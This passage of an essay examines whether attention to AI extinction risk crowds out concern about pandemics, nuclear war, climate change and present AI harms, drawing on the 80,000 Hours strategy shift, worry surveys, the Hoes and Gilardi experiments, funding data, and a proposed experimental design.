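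### An organisation that chose AI

80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do the most good, acted on much of this reasoning. In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), it announced that it would concentrate on helping the arrival of AGI go well. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016 but continued to research careers in many other areas. It now planned to do little or no research in those areas unless it was relevant to AI.

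Its main reasons were that AGI could plausibly arrive much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier, that few people were working on the risks, and that there was limited time to influence the technology before laws and norms became fixed. It called the decision a bet and acknowledged that other areas would become more neglected as a result.

It could keep advertising jobs in other fields without losing many AI jobs, but every article on another subject took time from an article on AI. Whether attention to one risk reduces attention to another can therefore depend on who has to do the work.

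When 80,000 Hours (2025) posted the announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter called Rocky argued that it should have set up a separate organisation for AI. In Rocky's view, newer groups could not quickly replace a trusted adviser with 13 years of experience in many fields. Rocky also argued that the change might be a mistake even for someone who cared only about AI, because if AI could transform the world within five years, specialists in nuclear weapons and pandemics needed to be doing their best work immediately.

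A member of staff at 80,000 Hours agreed that this work was still important, and said the organisation might yet launch a second website. But its existing site did not reflect how urgent it believed AI to be. The reply added that staff now asked how much each project would help AI go better, not how closely it was related to AI. Work on engineered pandemics could pass that test. The organisation still used a form of joint assessment, since staff had to think about how other risks and AI affect each other.

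Other critics objected to the process. *80000 hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community* accepts that the change may be justified but complains of a lack of transparency and consultation. Forum user untanglerfish asked 80,000 Hours to promise to return to its broader focus if investment in AI or progress on a chosen benchmark fell below a stated level by 2030. The organisation had said only that it would look for signs that the strategy was failing, and would need fairly strong reasons to change it.

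Until January 2026 the announcement referred to AGI "by 2030". It now refers to AGI within the next decade, and the organisation considers 2030 to 2035 more likely than any time before 2030. A delay of a few years makes little difference to the calculation above, so the organisation was consistent in keeping its strategy. Still, a public threshold would have made it easier for outsiders to judge how long a delay would lead the organisation to change its strategy.

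### A list that helped AI

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal-scale ...". Hundreds of people signed the statement, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. That September the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, quoted it in her annual speech to the European Parliament.

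The signatories listed AI alongside other risks, which seems to have raised its standing. Governments already spent money on preventing pandemics and nuclear war, so they could use the comparison to judge how seriously to take a danger that many people had thought of as science fiction. The comparison required no probabilities, which the signatories might never have agreed on. The statement's influence is uncertain because ChatGPT had appeared six months earlier and an open letter in March had already called for a pause in AI development.

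The statement also avoided several of the problems that critics see in joint assessments. It named extinction, so it was clearly not about misinformation or job losses, and it did not suggest waiting for better evidence. The other risks it named probably mattered too. Listing AI with nuclear war suggests that AI could kill a great many people, whereas the World Economic Forum's list, which includes inflation and asset bubbles, makes it easier to think of AI as one more economic problem.

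## Does concern about one risk reduce concern about another?

Crowding out is the loss of concern, money or political time for one risk because another receives more. Both sides in the dispute over joint assessment make claims about it. The 2023 statement on extinction risk may have increased attention to AI risk without reducing attention to pandemics or nuclear war, but nobody measured its effect on attention to any of the three.

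Political time is harder to expand than money or worry. A parliamentary committee that meets 30 times a year and spends ten meetings on AI has 20 left for everything else. Money is more flexible because a new donor or a larger budget can add to the total. Worry may have no fixed total, since a person can become more afraid of everything at once. Evidence that the public worries about several risks together therefore doesn't show that ministers or foundations can deal with them all.

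Researchers can reach different answers depending on whether they measure worry about each risk separately or relative to worry about other risks. Suppose a woman rates her worry about AI, pandemics and nuclear war at 5 out of 10 each. She reads a report that assesses all three together, and her ratings rise to 6 for AI and 8 for each of the others. She now worries more about AI than before, but if she divided a donation in proportion to her ratings, AI's share would fall from 33% to 27%.

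### A finite pool or a spreading worry

The psychologist Elke Weber proposed that people have a "finite pool of worry", so that a new fear displaces older ones. Early support came from the recession that began in 2008, when people facing money problems became more doubtful that climate change was real or serious. Ekinci and Van Lange contrast this idea with affect generalisation, in which worry about one issue spreads to others and raises overall worry.

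COVID-19 was a chance to test the two, because it gave almost everyone a large new worry within weeks. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and June 2020. Answers to three of four questions about the seriousness of climate change did not change significantly. On the fourth, about the threat to "you and your family", perceived seriousness fell by only 0.10 on a five-point scale. People also became slightly more convinced that climate change was real and that humans were causing it.

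The second survey took place after three months of lockdown. Even then, 55% called climate change the bigger threat to the future of the world, and 33% chose COVID-19. For the UK alone, the two were almost equal.

People paid much less attention to climate change, even though they had not come to think it mattered less. Evensen and colleagues also examined almost 124 million tweets from the UK and found that the share containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145% in the year before March 2020 to 0.064% in the following months.

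The survey had no comparison group that lived through those 14 months without a pandemic. Climate protests, Australian wildfires and a new British emissions law came in the same period, and they may have raised concern while COVID-19 lowered it. The questions were also more about beliefs than feelings, so someone could have kept the same beliefs but worried less.

Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, asked people in the United States, Italy and China directly about worry. An early account of the project, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (2020), describes about 15,000 survey responses collected from six cities between December 2019 and August 2020, another 5,000 from across the United States, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. As attention to COVID-19 and worry about it rose, attention to climate change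 fell, but worry about climate change did not. The researchers concluded that there may be a finite pool of attention, but they found little evidence for a finite pool of worry.

People who worried more about COVID-19 tended to worry more about climate change. The supplement to *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* reports that, in the American sample, each extra point of COVID-19 worry was associated with 0.49 more points of climate worry, after adjusting for politics, age, income and education. Some people are more anxious than others, which could explain much of this. But Sisco and colleagues also followed individuals over time, and found that when a person's worry about COVID-19 rose, their worry about climate change tended to be higher too.

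As COVID-19 took up more of the news and social media, climate change and terrorism took up less, but the economy and unemployment took up more, probably because the pandemic was putting people out of work. If so, a report that explains how AI could contribute to a pandemic or a war might draw attention to all three, while a report that only lists them might leave them competing for attention, though nobody has tested this for AI.

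*COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry* found that tweets about climate change expressed less fear and anger on days with more COVID-19 cases and deaths, which supports the finite-pool hypothesis. But the calmer tone could also mean that different people were tweeting. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a 2025 review, calls the evidence mixed and cites research in which climate worry fell during armed conflicts.

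Another experiment suggests that both hypotheses can be partly right. Researchers surveyed some people about the coronavirus pandemic and others about climate change. Each group gave more support to policies against the danger its survey covered, but people who wanted action on one danger were also more likely to want action on the other.

Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change may have become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry, since opinions tend to settle as people get used to a subject. Most people have been thinking about advanced AI for a few years at most, so a new crisis might displace concern about it more easily than concern about climate change.

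### What surveys of fear can show

Pew Research Center's *Americans see different global threats facing the country now than in March* (2022) shows how hard it is to detect crowding out in ordinary polls. As TechNewsLit reports, the share of Americans who called infectious disease a major threat fell from 76% in March 2020 to 57% two years later. If people had a fixed amount of worry, this drop should have left more for other threats. The share for climate change slipped from 58% to 54%, but the share for the global economy rose from 55% to 63%, and Russia had just invaded Ukraine. Someone who thinks worry is finite could say that it had moved to the economy and Russia.

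In a March 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 3,605 adults, Americans were less likely than in the past to see most of the listed issues as threats. This seems to count against the idea that people have a fixed pool of worry, unless their worry had moved to something that wasn't on the list. Because that exception could explain almost any poll result, polls can rarely disprove the idea.

AI has recently joined such lists. In Chapman University's 2026 survey of American fears, AI "harming the political process" came third and AI "hurting the economy" seventh, both well above climate change, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026). These ranks can't show that fear of AI reduced other fears, because two new entries in a top ten displace two others even if nobody fears them less. The percentages are more useful, and the Bengali-language outlet Kishor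 Alo (2026) gives them for the whole top ten. About 52% feared AI's effect on politics and 58% feared American involvement in a world war, which rose from sixth place to second in the same year. Chapman had only just added the question about AI and politics, so its arrival in third place doesn't show that this fear rose suddenly.

Neither of the two leading AI fears is about losing control of an advanced system, so the list is weak evidence of how many people worry about that.

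RAND's *U.S. Adults' Perceptions of Six Possible Global Threats and Hazards* comes closer to joint assessment. It covers the same six dangers as RAND's risk assessment for the US government, from AI to supervolcanoes. Such a survey can help officials see where public and expert opinion differ. But to find out whether more worry about one danger lowers worry about another, researchers need to follow the same people over time or change what some participants read.

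### An experiment on two kinds of AI risk

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) varied what people read to test a common complaint that talk of extinction distracts the public from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs.

The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments in 2024 with a total of 10,800 participants, none of whom took part in more than one. The February experiment had 3,000 American participants, the May experiment had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the June experiment had 4,800 Americans.

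One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as an existential danger. A second group read about AI's immediate harms and a third about its benefits, while a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the headlines would differ in content but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

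The table shows the effects of the existential headlines. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, adjusted because the researchers tested many hypotheses. Researchers usually take a result seriously if this value is below 0.05.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
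| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
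| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made AI seem more capable of existential harm. Six of the seven effects on perceptions of immediate harms were also increases, though only one was clearly more than chance. Participants in every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

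The exception is the drop of 0.42 in May, which just missed the usual standard for statistical significance. A plausible explanation is that unfair hiring software may seem less serious to someone who has just read about the end of humanity. But the effect did not appear in June, when the sample was larger and each participant rated every statement instead of one per category. The 95% range for June is roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a large drop is unlikely but a small one remains possible.

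A bigger limitation for the argument about joint assessment is that the experiment compares two kinds of AI risk, not AI with wars or pandemics. Hoes and Gilardi did ask about the importance of other societal issues, which would be more relevant, but their article gives no result for that question. Nor can we infer from this table whether talk of chatbots and job losses distracts people from extinction, because that depends on how headlines about immediate risks affect existential concern.

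Reading five headlines is also very little exposure. People who read about AI every day for three years might get used to the warnings or grow tired of the subject. Editors might meanwhile run fewer stories about other subjects, and experiments on individual readers can't detect that change.

### Which warnings move people

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested which messages about AI might lead people to sign a petition or contact a politician. In October 2025, 1,063 American adults each answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of 18 messages, and the respondent picked the most and the least compelling. There were three messages each on jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

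Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk scored lowest overall, and ranked last or second-to-last among most groups of respondents. Trippenbach and colleagues, who want the public to demand stronger AI rules, recommend building support around jobs and children.

The test can't measure crowding out, because it made people choose between messages. Someone who found all four frightening still had to call one the least compelling. The test does suggest how campaigners' choices might cause crowding out. If they follow the advice, the public will hear less about extinction, even if people can worry about extinction and jobs together. The resulting laws might still help with both, depending on what they require.

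Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, but did better than messages about existential risk. This weakly suggests that linking AI to a familiar danger could help. The comparison did not test a joint frame, though, because the weapons messages described a different danger posed by AI and did not present several risks side by side.

The same article reports a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, in which respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Chapman's respondents seem to have put AI above climate change less than a year later. The surveys differ in country and date, but they also asked different questions, and a person can be very afraid of what AI will do to politics without naming AI as one of the world's most important problems.

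### Political time and money

Arguments that talk of extinction distracts from AI's present harms were loudest in 2023, after several prominent warnings about extinction. Policymakers still addressed present harms that year, which suggests that the warnings had not crowded them out. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as more extreme dangers, and members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and interference in elections.

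The AI Safety Summit in Britain the next month is better evidence for crowding out. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and one dealt with democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers had said they thought existing international processes and national governments could better handle present harms. With only four roundtables on risk, the agenda had to leave some subjects out, whatever the public was worried about.

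Grants for work on AI's present harms also continued. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, an increase from $114,000 to about $443,000 a year. Ford also increased its yearly support for the Distributed AI Research Institute. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects. In October 2025, a group of ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, announced $500 million over five years under the name Humanity AI.

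Google search data show a similar pattern. In a simple causal model of searches since January 2022, interest in existential risk from AI mostly had no detectable effect on interest in AI ethics campaigners and organisations. It was associated with somewhat fewer searches about copyright and somewhat more for the Algorithmic Justice League. The model leaves out many things that could affect both kinds of search, so this is weak evidence.

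ChatGPT had made every question about AI more prominent, so none of these figures shows what would have happened without the warnings about extinction. Suppose that funding for present harms rises from $100 million to $150 million, but would have risen to $180 million without the warnings. The warnings have then crowded out $30 million, although the total has grown by half. Grants also follow public debate slowly, so money promised in 2023 may reflect decisions made before the warnings. Still, the figures count against the stronger claim that the warnings left other work on AI with little support.

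The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan once made the distraction argument but later said he had been wrong. He thinks the feared distraction did not happen in either individuals' opinions or campaigners' influence on policy. In his view, those who work on AI safety and those who work on AI ethics have often benefited from each other's efforts, although they are generally unwilling to work together.

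### The complaint from the other side

People who want more attention for advanced AI fear that it will be overlooked in a long list of risks that includes wars, pandemics and climate change. Others fear the reverse. In July 2023, Blake Richards and three other AI researchers argued in the magazine *Noema* that making extinction from AI a global priority would probably distract people from climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and migration. They reasoned that human attention is finite and that people take cues from each other about where to direct it.

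The two complaints can't both describe the main effect in the same place at the same time, but each could be right somewhere. A technology company's safety team might neglect biological risks while a health ministry neglects AI. The COVID-19 studies give Richards and his co-authors some support on attention, but not on worry. Those studies can't show whether AI has ever had a share of public attention comparable to COVID-19's.

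Spending figures would help answer this question, but there seems to be no public data series for 2025 and 2026 that breaks down both government and charitable spending by catastrophic risk using consistent definitions. Such a series would be difficult to compile because a vaccine laboratory works on ordinary influenza as well as on pandemics that could kill a tenth of humanity, and nearly all spending on nuclear weapons maintains the hazard rather than reducing it.

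The size of each field roughly limits how much funding AI could have diverted from it. ClimateWorks, a foundation that tracks climate philanthropy, estimated that donors gave at least $9 billion to reduce climate change in 2023. Even if all of Humanity AI's $100 million a year came from climate donors, it would be only about 1% of that. Private funders give nuclear policy only tens of millions of dollars a year, so losing a single large donor to AI could seriously damage that field.

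A fall in funding for work on other risks doesn't prove that AI caused it. The MacArthur Foundation, then the largest private funder of nuclear policy, announced in 2021 that it would leave the field, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. In August 2025 the US health department began to wind down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million, citing doubts about how well such vaccines work. These cuts would look like crowding out if plotted against the rise of AI, but AI probably didn't cause them.

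### A missing experiment

No published experiment appears to compare a message about AI alone with one that presents AI alongside other catastrophes. *The End of the World*, a research proposal from the Oregon Research Institute, includes a related question about how people judge the need to act on extreme hazards when action has downsides for other global problems. An experiment comparing the two messages would not be hard to run.

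Researchers could randomly assign people to read one of four articles of the same length. The first would be about an unrelated topic. The second would contain a passage on advanced AI and some neutral material. The third would contain the same AI passage with passages on pandemics and nuclear war, and the fourth would also explain how the three risks interact. The AI passage needs to be identical because readers of the third and fourth articles might otherwise worry less about AI simply from having read less about it.

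Participants would then rate their worry about each risk separately, so every rating could rise. They would also divide $100 and ten hours of a committee's time among the risks, so giving more to one would leave less for the others. Some could make real donations. If the joint articles left worry about AI unchanged but reduced its share of the money, the critics would have found crowding out in the measure that matters most to them. If readers of the fourth article gave more to projects that reduce several risks, supporters of joint assessment would have evidence that explaining interactions changes priorities, but not that it improves them.

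The researchers would need about 1,570 people in each group, or about 6,300 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation between two groups. Hoes and Gilardi recruited more than that. Sending participants a new article every week for three months, and surveying them again a month later, would come closer to the effect of sustained coverage.

The most useful participants would be officials and grantmakers, who decide how to use political time and money, but there are far fewer of them. With 100 in each group, the researchers could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, so they could easily miss a moderate shift in officials' priorities.
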